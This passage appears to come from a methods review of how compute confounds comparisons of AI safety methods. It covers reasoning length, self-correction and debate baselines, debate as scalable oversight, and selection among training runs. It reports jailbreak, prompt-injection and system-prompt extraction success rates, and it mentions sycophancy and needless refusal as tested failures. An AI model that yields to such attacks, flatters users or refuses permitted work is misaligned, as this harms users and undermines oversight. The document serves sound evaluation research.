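| Average attempts per success | 11.0 | 16.8 | 15.6 | 15.9 | 22.6 |
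| Success of attacks found at other levels | 36% | 30% | 21% | 20% | 19% |

With 20 successes per level, the averages are imprecise. If every attempt at a given level had the same chance of success, the difference between the lowest and highest levels would be about two standard errors, and the experiment could not rank the middle three. The second row has another problem, because each level was attacked with a different set of prompts, those that had beaten the other levels. If more reasoning makes a model harder to attack, the prompts used against level 1 were stronger on average, since they had all beaten higher levels. This would exaggerate the fall from 36% to 19%.

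Even so, OpenAI changed only the reasoning effort, and attack success on many unambiguous tasks fell close to zero. A safety method that makes the model reason for longer could produce the same fall even if its text about safety policy contributed nothing. Researchers who test such a method against hidden instructions therefore need a baseline that reasons for as long. On ambiguous misuse prompts, where more reasoning brought little benefit, a large gain is less likely to come from length alone.

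Researchers comparing safety methods also need to record how long each model actually reasoned. At every effort level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often on the 5% of cases with the longest reasoning than on cases with reasoning of median length. Zaremba and colleagues suspect that the model was stuck in unproductive loops. Difficult cases may also both lengthen the reasoning and make attacks more likely to succeed. Either way, longer reasoning within one effort level would correlate with less safety, even though raising the level improves safety. Two conditions with the same effort setting may also use different amounts of reasoning because an attacker can induce a model to reason less, which worked better on o1-mini than on o1-preview.

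### Enforced lengths on open models

Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, tested whether these results extend to smaller, open models. They gave 12 reasoning models with 7 to 32 billion parameters budgets of 100 to 16,000 reasoning tokens, which they enforced by budget forcing, a technique from Muennighoff and colleagues. When the reasoning reaches the budget, the system inserts a marker that ends it and prompts for a final answer. If the reasoning ends early, the system adds the word "Wait" to make the model continue.

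In the first test, Wu and colleagues placed an unrelated instruction in the data the model had to process and counted how often the model ignored it. QwQ-32B ignored it about 35% of the time with 100 tokens of reasoning and about 75% with 16,000. In the second test, they tried to extract a secret from the model's prompt, and QwQ-32B's resistance rose from about 60% to 80%. They attribute both gains to explicit instructions in their prompts, such as not to follow any instructions in the data. Longer reasoning gave the models more opportunity to identify and apply these rules.

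In the third test, which used harmful requests from 45 categories, Qwen3-8B refused about 70% of the requests at every budget from 100 to 16,000 tokens. This agrees with OpenAI's result on misuse prompts, and Wu and colleagues, like OpenAI, suggest ambiguity as the reason.

Longer reasoning can even make a model less safe. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) reports an experiment on DeepSeek-R1 models of three sizes. As the cap on reasoning fell from 1,024 tokens to fewer than ten, attack success on the StrongREJECT prompts fell almost steadily, and it was lowest with no reasoning at all. On the WildJailbreak prompts, attack success stayed high down to about 32 tokens and dropped sharply only at extremely short lengths. If a safety method lengthened such a model's reasoning, its headline result could understate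 its benefit, because the extra length would itself raise attack success.

All these results concern the final answer. When Wu and colleagues instead judged the reasoning, which an adversary might be able to read, the trend reversed. As the reasoning of a 14-billion-parameter R1 model grew from 100 to 16,000 tokens, its robustness to inserted instructions fell from about 90% to below 20%. Its resistance to secret extraction also fell sharply, and robustness to harmful requests dropped by 20% to 40% across the models.

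Part of this reversal comes from probability. Suppose a reasoning text fails if any of its tokens is malicious, such as part of a secret. The first 16,000 tokens include the first 100, so the probability of at least one malicious token cannot fall as the text gets longer. If each token has at least a probability p of being malicious, whatever came before it, the probability of a failure within L tokens is at least 1 − (1 − p)ᴸ. If p is one in 10,000, this bound is about 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. Real models may not have a fixed minimum risk at every token, but a judge who reads more text still has more chances to find something unsafe.

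How much the reversal matters depends on what the adversary wants. A secret that appears in visible reasoning has leaked, even if the final answer omits it. But Wu and colleagues acknowledge that an attacker who inserts instructions usually cares about the final output, so a failure confined to the reasoning is less worrying. Hiding the reasoning still leaves some risk, because some systems can call external tools while they reason. In a simulation of such a system, Phi-4-reasoning's robustness to unsafe tool calls fell from 100% at 100 tokens to about 87% at 8,000.

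### Why robust models may gain more

Extra reasoning helped less against manipulated images. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (McDonald, Lei and colleagues, 2025) reports that, on one set of images altered to mislead a classifier, the attack success rate for an o1 model with vision fell only from 46% to 39% at the highest level of compute. The paper proposes the Robustness from Inference Compute Hypothesis (RICH), which holds that extra compute at answer time helps more when the model's training data better reflects the components of the attacked input. Reasoning can help a model apply a rule such as "ignore misleading text", but only if the model can still follow instructions when the input is distorted.

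To test this, McDonald and colleagues compared three related vision-language models with no, light and extensive adversarial training. An attacker gradually altered an image until the model misdescribed it, and they measured robustness by the number of steps this took. They added defensive text to the prompt and repeated part of it up to five times, as a crude way of increasing compute. The table gives the average number of steps over 12 image tasks, with large alterations allowed.

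| Adversarial training | No defensive text | Text once | Text five times |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.2 | 7.2 | 7.4 |
| Light | 6.7 | 8.0 | 9.2 |
| Extensive | 25.4 | 50.8 | 63.2 |

The most robust model gained by far the most, as the hypothesis predicts. But two-thirds of its gain came from adding the text once. In the example McDonald and colleagues print, the text correctly describes the object and tells the model to trust this description over the image, so the first copy adds useful content as well as tokens. Repeating the text comes closer to adding length alone. It gained the model a further 12.4 steps, which is not much larger than the averages' standard errors of 8 to 10 steps.

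A second experiment used 200 altered images and allowed the models either 5 tokens for a direct answer or 500 for a chain of thought. Accuracy rose from 38% to 44.5% for the model without adversarial training, from 56% to 65.5% for the lightly trained one, and from 62% to 73% for the extensively trained one. Only the last two gains were significant at the 1% level, but this doesn't show that they were larger than the first, and 200 images provide only weak evidence of a difference. Other models provide some further evidence. Two much larger models without adversarial training gained only 0.5 and 5 points on a harder version of the task, and a 20-billion-parameter reasoning model gained significantly from thousands of extra tokens only after the researchers had trained its image-processing component against attacks.

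These results are a real example of the four-cell comparison. Comparing the untrained model at 5 tokens with the extensively trained one at 500 would show a gain of 35 points, from 38% to 73%. The trained model leads by 24 points when both use 5 tokens and by 28.5 when both use 500, but the models also differ in other ways, so these gaps do not isolate the effect of adversarial training. Image experiments cannot establish whether the same pattern holds for safety training on text. If it does, a comparison at a single reasoning length would understate or overstate the effect of training at other lengths.

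### Two rankings of reasoning models

Two studies appear to disagree about whether reasoning models are safer. *What Matters For Safety Alignment?* (Li, Zhen and colleagues, 2026) tested 32 open models on five sets of harmful prompts, using 56 jailbreak techniques as well as attacks that imitated the model's own reasoning. The three safest were all reasoning models: GPT-OSS-20B, Qwen3-Next-80B-A3B-Thinking and GPT-OSS-120B. The researchers took this as evidence that reasoning makes models significantly safer. *Alignment-Weighted DPO* (Hu, Datla and colleagues, 2026) found that two other reasoning models, Phi-4-Reasoning and Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus, did significantly worse on safety tests than models trained with the paper's own method.

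Neither comparison isolates the effect of reasoning length. The models that Li and colleagues ranked come from different developers and had different safety training. The most vulnerable models in the ranking also include reasoning models distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (trained to imitate its reasoning).

The same study contains a better test, because some models can answer with or without extended reasoning. On one benchmark, without the attacks that imitate reasoning, four such models gave unsafe responses 16.3% of the time with extended reasoning and 9.3% without it. But Li and colleagues count a response as unsafe if either the reasoning or the answer is unsafe. Counting only final answers, the rate with reasoning was 10.8%, so most of the 7-point gap came from judging the additional text. Unsafe final answers were more common with reasoning for Qwen3-32B (13.3% against 7.0%) but less common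 for GLM-4.5-Air (9.1% against 14.9%). Reasoning lowered the average success rate of the strongest attacks across all the models in the study. Because each model decided how long to reason, these comparisons measure the effect of switching reasoning on, not of using a given number of tokens.

The models that Hu and colleagues trained also reason before answering. They differ from the Phi-4 models in their reasoning training and their base models, and the comparison does not equalise how long the models reason. Hu and colleagues conclude that general reasoning ability is not enough and that models need training to reason about safety in particular. This is compatible with Li and colleagues' ranking, since a developer can train a reasoning model heavily on safety or hardly at all.

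### Separating content from length

The simplest control is to give both conditions the same limit on reasoning tokens, although they may use different amounts of it. Budget forcing solves this by extending short reasoning and cutting off long reasoning. But a model interrupted mid-argument may answer worse than one that planned a short argument, and a model forced to continue may only repeat itself. Researchers should therefore compare the conditions at several enforced lengths and also report how long the models reason without enforcement.

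A second control is to run the baseline at a higher reasoning effort. In OpenAI's test with human attackers, the attackers needed roughly twice as many attempts per success at the highest level as at the lowest, so a method tested at the highest level needs to beat the ordinary model at that level. This control is especially relevant when a model can recognize the harm only by inference. *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) compares two safety-tuned versions of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with the original. Both versions scored 100% for safety when they could retrieve the harmful objective directly, but they were less reliable when they had to piece it together from fragments. Running the original model with more reasoning would show whether that alone could improve safety as much as the tuning.

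The effort control shows whether a method beats simply asking for more reasoning. It does not fully separate content from length, because a model at high effort may also write more about safety. *Does Verbose Chain-of-Thought Really Help?* (2026) similarly argues that prompts for longer reasoning change what the model writes as well as how much it writes.

Researchers can isolate the effect of the safety content by adding a condition with equally long reasoning that does not concern safety. For example, the unsafe-response rate might be 20% for direct answers, 16% after 300 tokens of neutral reasoning and 9% after 300 tokens of safety reasoning. The safety content would then account for 7 points of the 11-point reduction, and reasoning of any kind would account for the other 4.

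Neutral text is hard to choose. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) shows that filler tokens with no information about a problem can raise a model's accuracy above that of a direct answer. The effect's size depends on the filler, the task and the prompt, and some fillers appear to work partly by changing the model's general behaviour. A single filler condition therefore can't be assumed to have no effect. Two different neutral conditions would be more informative, such as reasoning about the style of the reply and reasoning about an unrelated topic.

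Hu and colleagues come close to this control. They fine-tuned four base models on ordinary examples, on safety examples, on examples with step-by-step reasoning, and on reasoning examples that included safety. The table shows average attack success rates.

| Base model | Ordinary examples | Safety examples | Reasoning examples | Reasoning with safety |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B | 39.7% | 26.0% | 28.5% | 7.6% |
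| Llama-3.2-3B | 32.0% | 11.3% | 24.0% | 7.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 33.6% | 9.2% | 16.4% | 5.4% |
| Mistral-7B | 41.0% | 30.2% | 25.2% | 6.6% |

Replacing ordinary examples with reasoning examples that included safety content lowered attack success by 24 to 34 points. Reasoning examples without safety content produced between a third and three-fifths of this drop. Adding the safety content lowered the rate by a further 11 to 21 points, which is good evidence that the content matters. This further drop is not a clean measure of the content's effect, because the table does not show whether the models in the last two columns reasoned for equally long, and their training data also differed.

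The share of reasoning that concerns safety is weaker evidence. *RAPO* (2026) reports that this share is higher when models refuse than when a jailbreak succeeds. But models may write more about safety because they are already going to refuse. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (2026) supports this explanation. It finds that a model's internal state at the start of its reasoning largely predicts whether it will refuse, and that later apparent deliberation has only a limited influence on the outcome.

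Another control is therefore to stop the trained model from reasoning before it answers. Hu and colleagues tried a version of this by adding a marker to the prompt that was meant to make their models skip the reasoning stage, and they report that safety remained strong. If the models did skip it, much of the gain must come from what they learned in training. Giving the baseline more reasoning tokens would then not make the comparison fair, and the baseline would need an equivalent amount of training.

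## Critique, revision and debate against plain resampling

A model can also use extra computation to revise an answer it has already written. In Self-Refine, a model drafts an answer, criticises it and rewrites it, so three rounds of criticism and rewriting take seven calls. In a debate between three copies of a model, each copy answers once and then revises twice after reading the others' answers, which takes nine calls. In *Sample More, Reflect Less*, Iliya Mirzaei measured how much text small models generate this way on school mathematics problems. A single reasoned answer took about 300 tokens, Self-Refine between 1,400 and 1,800, and debate about 2,600. These counts exclude the drafts, criticisms and rival answers that the model has to read at each step.

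Any gain from Self-Refine or debate over a single answer comes with roughly five to nine times as many tokens. The tokens used in one debate are enough to generate about nine independent answers and take a majority vote, a method called self-consistency. Self-consistency is the natural baseline because it works at any budget and involves no criticism or discussion.

### Early comparisons at equal cost

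Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, repeated a debate experiment by Du and colleagues with three copies of GPT-3.5 on GSM8K, a benchmark of school word problems. Du and colleagues had compared debate with self-consistency over three answers, one per agent. But three agents produce six answers after one round of debate and nine after two, so Huang and colleagues also ran self-consistency with six and nine answers.

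| Answers generated per question | Self-consistency | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 82.5% | |
| 6 | 85.3% | 83.2% (one round) |
| 9 | 88.2% | 83.0% (two rounds) |

A single answer scored 76.7%. Debate scored well above that and looked slightly better than self-consistency with three samples. But when both methods used nine answers, debate scored 5 points lower than self-consistency.

In 2024, Wang and colleagues turned this check into a general argument about budgets, and later work usually starts from their study. Within their cap of 20 queries, self-consistency could sample 20 answers. Debate ran six agents for three rounds (18 queries), and Reflexion made ten attempts with nine reflections between them (19 queries). Counting queries understates debate's compute use, because from the second round each agent also reads the others' answers. Debate fell further behind when the researchers counted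 tokens.

Wang and colleagues suggest that debate wastes compute because the agents' answers become too similar. The answers grew less varied from one round to the next, and an agent that reads several copies of the same mistake may adopt it. Independent samples don't influence each other. Self-consistency's lead had exceptions. On the HotpotQA benchmark, for example, a strategy that plans before solving did better once it also took a majority vote.

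Huang and colleagues also tested self-correction by a single model that receives no hint about whether its answer is right. GPT-4's accuracy on GSM8K fell from 95.5% with one call to 91.5% with three and 89.0% with five. On a multiple-choice test of common sense, GPT-3.5 fell from 75.8% to 41.8%, because it often abandoned a correct option when asked to look for problems. These results need no compute-matched baseline, because an unequal budget can cast doubt on a result only when the condition that used more compute wins, and here it lost.

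Earlier studies reported gains from self-correction because they used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising. Revising this way raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on GSM8K from 75.9% to 84.3%. A safety evaluation has the same flaw if the method being tested keeps revising a reply until the evaluation's own judge approves it.

A weaker prompt can disadvantage a baseline as much as a smaller budget can. Huang and colleagues reran a published self-correction method on a constrained writing task, and its seven calls raised the score from 53.0 to 61.1. But the feedback prompt contained more informative instructions than the prompt for the first draft. When the researchers improved the first prompt, a single call scored 81.8, and self-correction then lowered the score to 75.1.

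### A matched test with error bars

Wang and colleagues used 100 questions per dataset and reported no confidence intervals, so chance could explain many of the differences they found. Mirzaei repeated the comparison as a designed experiment, with 150 questions each from GSM8K and MATH-500, a set of competition problems. He tested Qwen2.5 models with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters.

The seven methods were a single chain of thought, a version that plans first, Self-Refine, two versions of Reflexion, debate, and best-of-8 with the model choosing among its own answers. All seven ran on the two smaller models and four also ran on the largest, which makes 36 comparisons. No method was given the correct answers.

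Mirzaei compared each method with a baseline that used the same number of tokens. To build the baseline, Mirzaei generated 16 independent answers per question, then repeatedly drew between 1 and 16 of them and took the majority vote. Averaging 200 draws at each sample size gave a curve of accuracy against tokens, with no need to generate more answers. Mirzaei then counted the tokens each method actually used, including those in every critique and discarded draft, and read the baseline's accuracy off the curve at that count. Where the count fell between those for two sample sizes, Mirzaei drew a straight line between the two points. Because the curve flattens as it rises, the line runs slightly below it and gives the method a small advantage.

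On GSM8K with the 3-billion-parameter model, debate scored 86.7% using 2,681 tokens. A single chain of thought scored 83.3%, so a conventional comparison would show a gain of 3.4 points for debate. But 2,681 tokens are also enough for about nine independent answers, and self-consistency with that budget scored 89.0%, 2.3 points higher than debate. In all four settings where debate ran, it beat the single chain by 2 to 3.4 points but trailed self-consistency with a matched budget by 2.3 to 5.6 points.

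Mirzaei calculated a paired confidence interval for each difference by resampling the questions 10,000 times. Each resample compares the method and the baseline on the same questions, so variation in difficulty largely cancels out. For debate on GSM8K with the 3-billion-parameter model, the interval runs from 6.5 points worse to 1.7 points better. The experiment could typically detect differences of about 5 or 6 points, so it could have missed a smaller benefit.

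After a correction for testing several methods in each setting, ten of the 36 comparisons significantly favoured the baseline, by 3.6 to 14.1 points, none significantly favoured the method, and the other 26 were inconclusive. All ten significant losses were by Self-Refine, best-of-8 or a version of Reflexion that always retries. In these three methods, the model assesses or rewrites its own work, and they scored below the baseline in all 18 of their comparisons. That consistency is better evidence than the count of ten, because a stricter correction across all 36 comparisons leaves only two significant losses.

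Mirzaei capped each call at 1,024 tokens and counted any answer cut off by the cap as wrong. The cap cut off more than a tenth of some methods' answers on MATH-500, but it hardly affects a vote, which needs only some of its samples to finish. On the questions that every method and every sample completed, two comparisons now significantly favour the method. Planning first gains 8.5 points on the 3-billion-parameter model, and best-of-8 gains 2.7 points on the largest. These subsets leave out the longer and harder questions, so neither analysis is clearly the right one.

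The compute measure probably favours the methods, because it counts only generated tokens. Best-of-8 also has to process eight full solutions as input before choosing one. When Mirzaei included input tokens, the largest deficit grew from 14.1 points to 16.8. Self-Refine and Reflexion also take longer, because their steps must run in sequence, while independent samples can run at the same time.

### Choosing an answer and counting answers

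Comparing two procedures at equal compute does not show which part of the losing procedure made it do worse. For best-of-8, Mirzaei could isolate the final step, in which the model chooses one of eight answers, by returning the most common of those same eight answers instead.

| Model and benchmark | Model chooses | Most common answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5B, GSM8K | 71.3% | 79.3% |
| 1.5B, MATH-500 | 46.7% | 58.0% |
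| 3B, GSM8K | 84.0% | 89.3% |
| 3B, MATH-500 | 52.0% | 69.3% |
| 7B, GSM8K | 90.7% | 92.7% |
| 7B, MATH-500 | 71.3% | 72.7% |

Both columns use the same set of answers, so only the method of choosing among them can explain the gap. Counting also uses slightly less compute, because it skips the call that picks a winner. The differences are significant for the two smaller models but not for the largest.

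The gap closes mainly because the larger model agrees with the majority more often. On GSM8K, the model's choice differed from the most common answer on 30 questions at 1.5 billion parameters and on 8 at 7 billion. When the two differed and one was right, the model was right at most a third of the time, even at the largest size. Mirzaei cites a study by Zhang, Xu and colleagues in which a model trained to verify answers beat majority voting at about 7 billion parameters. Results from an untrained self-check may therefore predict poorly how well a trained selector performs.

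A bug in Mirzaei's analysis code almost hid this result. The code first scored best-of-8 by the majority vote of its samples instead of by the answer the model chose. This made the method look about as good as the baseline, and the error wasn't visible in the results table.

### A method that never ran

Reflexion retries only if the model judges its own answer to be incorrect. The smallest model judged its answer correct on all 300 questions, so it never retried, and its Reflexion result came from a single chain of thought followed by a short self-assessment. It scored 74.0% on GSM8K using 323 tokens, 3.9 points above the baseline at the same token count. When Mirzaei forced the model to reflect and retry three times, accuracy fell to 71.3% and token use rose to 1,197, which was 5 points below the baseline at that token count. The 3-billion-parameter model did retry, on 23% of the GSM8K questions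 and 69% of the MATH-500 questions.

The same run gives a rough idea of the noise. With no retries, Reflexion should have produced the same answers as the plain chain of thought, since both always picked the most likely next token. Yet they scored 74.0% and 72.0%, a difference of three questions. The confidence intervals account for variation from the choice of questions but not for this variation between runs.

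Safety methods often have a similar trigger, such as revising a reply only if the model considers its draft harmful. If the model never considers a draft harmful, the results reported for the method are just those of the original model. Reporting how often the revision step runs and how much compute the method actually uses makes this easy to spot.

### Why discussion may add little

*Debate or Vote* (Choi, Zhu and Li, 2025) gives a theoretical reason why debate might not beat voting. It represents an agent's belief as a tally of support for each possible answer. Suppose an agent has six units of support for the right answer and four for the wrong one, so it answers correctly 60% of the time. In a round of debate it sees five answers, including its own, and adds one unit for each. If the other agents are also right 60% of the time, it can expect to add three units for the right answer and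 two for the wrong one. The expected tally is then nine to six, which is still 60% for the right answer.

A particular debate can move the agent's belief either way, but the expected belief stays the same, a property that defines a martingale. By contrast, if votes are independent and each is right 60% of the time, the majority of five is right 68% of the time and the majority of fifteen 79%. Five agents who debate for two rounds also generate fifteen answers, but the extra ten don't make the average agent any more likely to be right.

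The proof assumes that agents count their peers' answers and ignore their reasons. This rules out the effect that supporters of debate expect, which is that good arguments persuade more often than bad ones. The theorem therefore shows that exchanging answers isn't enough, but experiments are needed to find out whether exchanging arguments helps. Choi and colleagues themselves improved debate by giving correct answers more influence.

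The experiments used five agents on seven benchmarks. With Qwen2.5-7B, voting on the agents' first answers averaged 77%, compared with 74% for the best form of debate and 72% for a single agent. With Llama-3.1-8B, the figures were 72%, 70% and 62%. Voting beat debate despite a smaller budget, since it needed only five answers, while a debate in which every agent revises twice needs fifteen.

The benchmark closest to safety was an exception. It tests whether a model's labels match human preferences between paired replies in the HH-RLHF dataset. With Llama, voting scored 50% and the best form of debate scored 54%. That debate used 30 answers over five rounds, and nobody tested a vote over 30 answers. All the scores were also close to the 50% expected from guessing between two replies.

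### From mathematics to unsafe answers

These results come mostly from mathematics and question answering, and the most careful ones come from models with at most 7 billion parameters. Self-consistency also works only when a program can compare the answers. Ten replies to a request for a phishing email will all be worded differently, so there is no most common reply to return. Mirzaei points out that the practical alternative on open-ended tasks is a weaker method, such as picking a sample at random, and that self-criticism may well beat it. Self-Refine was designed largely for such tasks, where a critique can improve a text in many small ways.

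For harmful requests, researchers could count refusals instead of answers, by sampling several replies and refusing if most are refusals. This can make a system more or less safe. In the simple model that Wang and colleagues use to explain self-consistency, more votes push each question towards always right or always wrong, depending on whether a single answer is right more than half the time. With a majority vote over nine replies, a prompt that gets an unsafe reply 10% of the time would get one in about 0.09% of cases, but a prompt that gets one 60% of the time would get one in 73%. Best-of-n with a safety selector avoids this problem but introduces the selector's errors.

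A majority vote is straightforward on multiple-choice safety tests. *Safety Under Scaffolding* (2026) compares direct calls to six models with three arrangements that use more calls, on tests of bias, truthfulness, sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) and needless refusal. The average safety score was 75.9% for direct calls, 75.0% for a multi-agent arrangement with one round of revision, and 68.6% for an arrangement that splits the task into parts. According to *I Used Safety Benchmarks to Test Agentic Scaffolding*, the study author's summary, most of the drop to 68.6% occurred because splitting the task lost the answer options.

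Extra calls did not raise the average safety score, and their effect depended on what the prompts asked for. Asking the models to check for bias made their answers more biased on a test where they already did well, while asking them to look for misconceptions improved truthfulness, where they made more errors. The increase in bias resembles what Huang and colleagues found, that a model asked to reconsider will often abandon a correct answer. The study did not test repeated sampling with a vote, so the gain in truthfulness has yet to be compared with a baseline that uses the same amount of compute.

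### Debate before a judge

Debate has a separate role in scalable oversight, the problem of supervising models that are more capable than their supervisors. Debaters argue in front of a judge, often a weaker model, and researchers measure the quality of the judge's verdict. The usual baseline is consultancy, in which a single model argues for one answer unopposed. Other baselines give the judge a proposed answer without any arguments, or have the judge decide alone. All three give the judge less text than a debate does.

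Pallavi Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, compared such protocols on 100 GSM8K questions, each with one correct and one plausible wrong answer. GPT-4o-mini judged arguments from stronger models. The researchers scored each protocol by how much better an agent does when it argues for the truth than when it argues for the falsehood. They did not score by judge accuracy because current models usually choose to argue for the truth, so a judge that believed every argument would score very well while providing no oversight.

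The score runs from −2 to 2. Debate scored between 1.37 and 1.42, a judge working alone 1.24, a judge who heard one argument 1.23, and consultancy between 0.28 and 0.37. If a lone judge gives the correct answer probability q, its score is 4q − 2, so a score of 1.24 corresponds to an average probability of about 81%. By the same conversion, the average is about 85% for debates in which both sides speak at once.

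Unequal budgets don't explain consultancy's poor result, because the judge did worse after a conversation than it did alone. Debate's lead is less secure. Pallavi Sudhir and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to adjust for how much "information" or "intelligence" each protocol gives the judge, and they report no token counts. Doubling the debate from two turns to four made no significant difference, which suggests that the amount of argument doesn't explain the lead. But the judge's prompt asked only for the symbol of the chosen option, so the lone judge had to answer mathematics problems without writing any working, whereas the debaters supplied working for it. Sampling such a judge repeatedly would probably add little. A fairer baseline would let it reason for as many tokens as a debate contains.

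### Weak judges and stronger debaters

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, studied judges that label a stronger model's answer as correct or incorrect. The stronger model acts as both the proposer, which writes the answer, and the critic, which decides whether to agree with it. In their version of consultancy, the proposer defends its own answer, so the model never has to argue for an answer it would reject.

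The researchers tested five pairs of debater and judge on programming problems and on ARC-AGI-2, a set of abstract visual puzzles. Debate beat consultancy by 14 to 16 macro-F1 points for three pairs and made no detectable difference for the other two. Macro-F1 gives equal weight to the judge's performance on correct and incorrect answers. The table shows one of the successful pairs, Qwen3.5 models on 976 programming problems. The right-hand column shows the results after the researchers replaced the judge with the debaters' own model.

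| What the judge reads besides the problem | 35B judge | 122B judge |
|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 0.661 | 0.801 |
| The answer and two speeches in its defence (consultancy) | 0.692 | 0.805 |
| The answer and the critic's opening | 0.846 | 0.847 |
| The answer and two rounds of speeches from both sides (debate) | 0.833 | 0.837 |

The main results don't include token counts, so the number of speeches is the closest available measure of how much each judge had to read. By that measure, length cannot explain the result. The critic's opening alone raised the 35B judge's score to 0.846, while two speeches from the proposer raised it only to 0.692. Adding the rebuttals did not improve the score further. The number of speeches is a crude measure, though, because a critic may use many reasoning tokens to write a short speech.

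Elasky and colleagues state that, at least in programming, debate's gain is not just a result of extra compute. They base this on a preliminary test with two independent consultants. Compared with using one consultant, this changed the score by an insignificant 2.1 points for the pair in the table and lowered it by 5.6 points for a pair that had not benefited from debate. The test shows that more advocacy is no substitute for a critic. But each consultant wrote and defended its own answer, and the judge gave a verdict on each, so some of the extra compute went into producing a second answer when the judge could have used it to check the first more carefully.

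The larger judge raised consultancy's score by 11 points and left debate's almost unchanged, so debate's lead shrank from 14.0 points to 3.3. More computation in the judge can thus replace much, but not all, of what the critic contributes. In the answer-only condition, the 122B judge examines the answer once and scores 0.801. When the 122B model is the critic and the 35B model makes the decision, the 122B model still examines the answer once, and the score is 0.846. The two budgets are roughly similar, apart from the small judge's own work. The comparison has limited practical relevance, however, because oversight by debate is meant for cases where nobody trusts the stronger model to judge.

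Another part of debate's original lead came from the judge's prompt. Its instructions to be sceptical of the proposer and construct its own check lowered the 35B judge's scores when there was no critic. A simpler prompt raised consultancy by 8 points and cut debate's lead to 7.3 points, which Elasky and colleagues treat as the more robust estimate. With both the simpler prompt and the larger judge, the lead was 1.9 points and no longer significant.

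Neither study includes a baseline in which the judge gives several independent verdicts on the same answer and takes a majority vote, using as much compute as a debate. The outcome of such a test is hard to predict. Voting would help if the judge usually rejects a wrong answer but sometimes accepts it. If the judge accepts the wrong answer most of the time, more verdicts would only confirm the error, but a critic could still help by pointing to an input on which the answer fails.

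Several conclusions hold without that test. A critic's opening improved single verdicts for three of the five pairs, and further rounds of argument produced no measurable improvement in either study. In the study of weak judges, gains appeared only where the critic was better than the unaided judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, as one would expect if the critic's information matters. Without the test, it remains unclear whether debate is a better use of computation than a more thorough judge, which a developer labeling answers on a fixed budget would need to know before choosing debate.

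## More training steps, more data and more tuning

Sampling, reasoning and debate use their extra compute when a model answers. A safety method can also use more compute in training, where readers are less likely to notice it, because two fine-tuned models of the same size take the same compute to run however much work went into each. One condition can get more training effort than the other in five common ways, each with its own control.

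| What the method gets more of | Control |
|---|---|
| Training steps or epochs (passes through the data) | Train the baseline for the same number of steps |
| Training examples | Give the baseline the same number of neutral examples |
| Data written by a stronger model | Have the same model write the baseline's data |
| Hyperparameter trials | Allow both conditions the same number of trials |
| Saved checkpoints to choose from | Fix one selection rule for both before seeing any results |

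Training steps are the simplest to control for, but doing so usually requires a new training run. Developers tend to lower the learning rate towards zero by the planned end of training, so adding steps to a finished baseline has little effect.

Neutral examples matter because fine-tuning on almost anything can change how often a model refuses. When Hu and colleagues fine-tuned four base models on ordinary examples, the average attack success rate fell by 8.7 points on Llama-3.2-3B, 5.5 on Llama-3.1-8B, 1.6 on Llama-2-7B and 0.4 on Mistral-7B. Those models had little safety training to lose, but Hu and colleagues cite earlier work showing that ordinary fine-tuning can weaken refusals in a model that already refuses harmful requests. A neutral control would then make the new method look better than it is, so researchers should also train a baseline on the same number of standard safety examples.

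Generating training data with a stronger model can take more compute than training on it. A 70-billion-parameter teacher uses about 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to generate one token, while an 8-billion-parameter student uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁰ FLOP to train on it once, roughly a third as much. The teacher's answers also pass on some of what it learned in its own training, which used far more compute.

Hu and colleagues train a model on pairs of better and worse answers that it generated and a judge scored. They say that building this data takes the most time in their method, even without a stronger teacher. When they reused pairs built with Llama-2-7B to train three other models, average attack success was between 1.7% and 3.1%, compared with 0.6% to 0.9% when each model had its own data. These rates are all low, but some of the method's advantage depends on repeating the slowest step for every model.

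### The best of twenty runs

Two training runs with identical settings seldom produce identical scores, because chance decides the order of the examples and the starting values of any new parameters. Suppose that a method's unsafe-response rate varies between runs with a standard deviation of 2 points, following a normal distribution. A team trains the model k times and reports the run with the lowest rate. On average, this run beats a typical one by 2 × eₖ points, where eₖ is the expected maximum of k independent draws from a standard normal distribution:

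eₖ = ∫ x · k · φ(x) · Φ(x)ᵏ⁻¹ dx

Here φ(x) is the probability density at x, and Φ(x) is the probability that a draw falls below x. The formula holds because x is the maximum when one of the k draws equals x and the other k − 1 fall below it.

| Runs | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 20 | 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected advantage over an average run (points) | 0 | 1.1 | 2.3 | 3.1 | 3.7 | 5.0 |

If the new method gets 20 runs and the baseline gets 5, the new method will appear about 1.4 points safer even if the two are equally good. If the baseline gets only one run, the apparent gain is 3.7 points. The first few runs matter most, so giving the baseline a handful of runs can remove much of the bias with little extra compute.

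A standard deviation of 2 points is realistic. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment*, Kumar, Smith and Yadav (2026) trained each model three times with different random seeds. For their standard baseline, the standard deviation of the harmful-response rate had a median of 1.8 points across nine combinations of model and benchmark, but ranged from 0.2 to 10.3. With a standard deviation of 10.3 points, the best of five runs would beat the average by about 12 points. Three runs give only a rough estimate of a standard deviation, but they are enough to show that variation between runs can be as large as many published gains.

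Choosing the best run on the test set makes the problem worse. Some of the variation between runs reflects real differences between the models, and some reflects how well each model happens to suit the test prompts. Suppose each source accounts for half the variance. A team that picks the best of 20 runs will report a gain of 3.7 points, but on new prompts the chosen model will be only about 1.9 points better than average. In general, the share of the gain that carries over to new prompts equals the share of the variance that comes from real differences.

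Choosing the model on a separate validation set of the same size, and then reporting its test score, would give a gain of 1.9 points, which is how much safer the chosen model actually is. This still isn't evidence for the method, because 20 runs of the baseline would have produced a similar gain.

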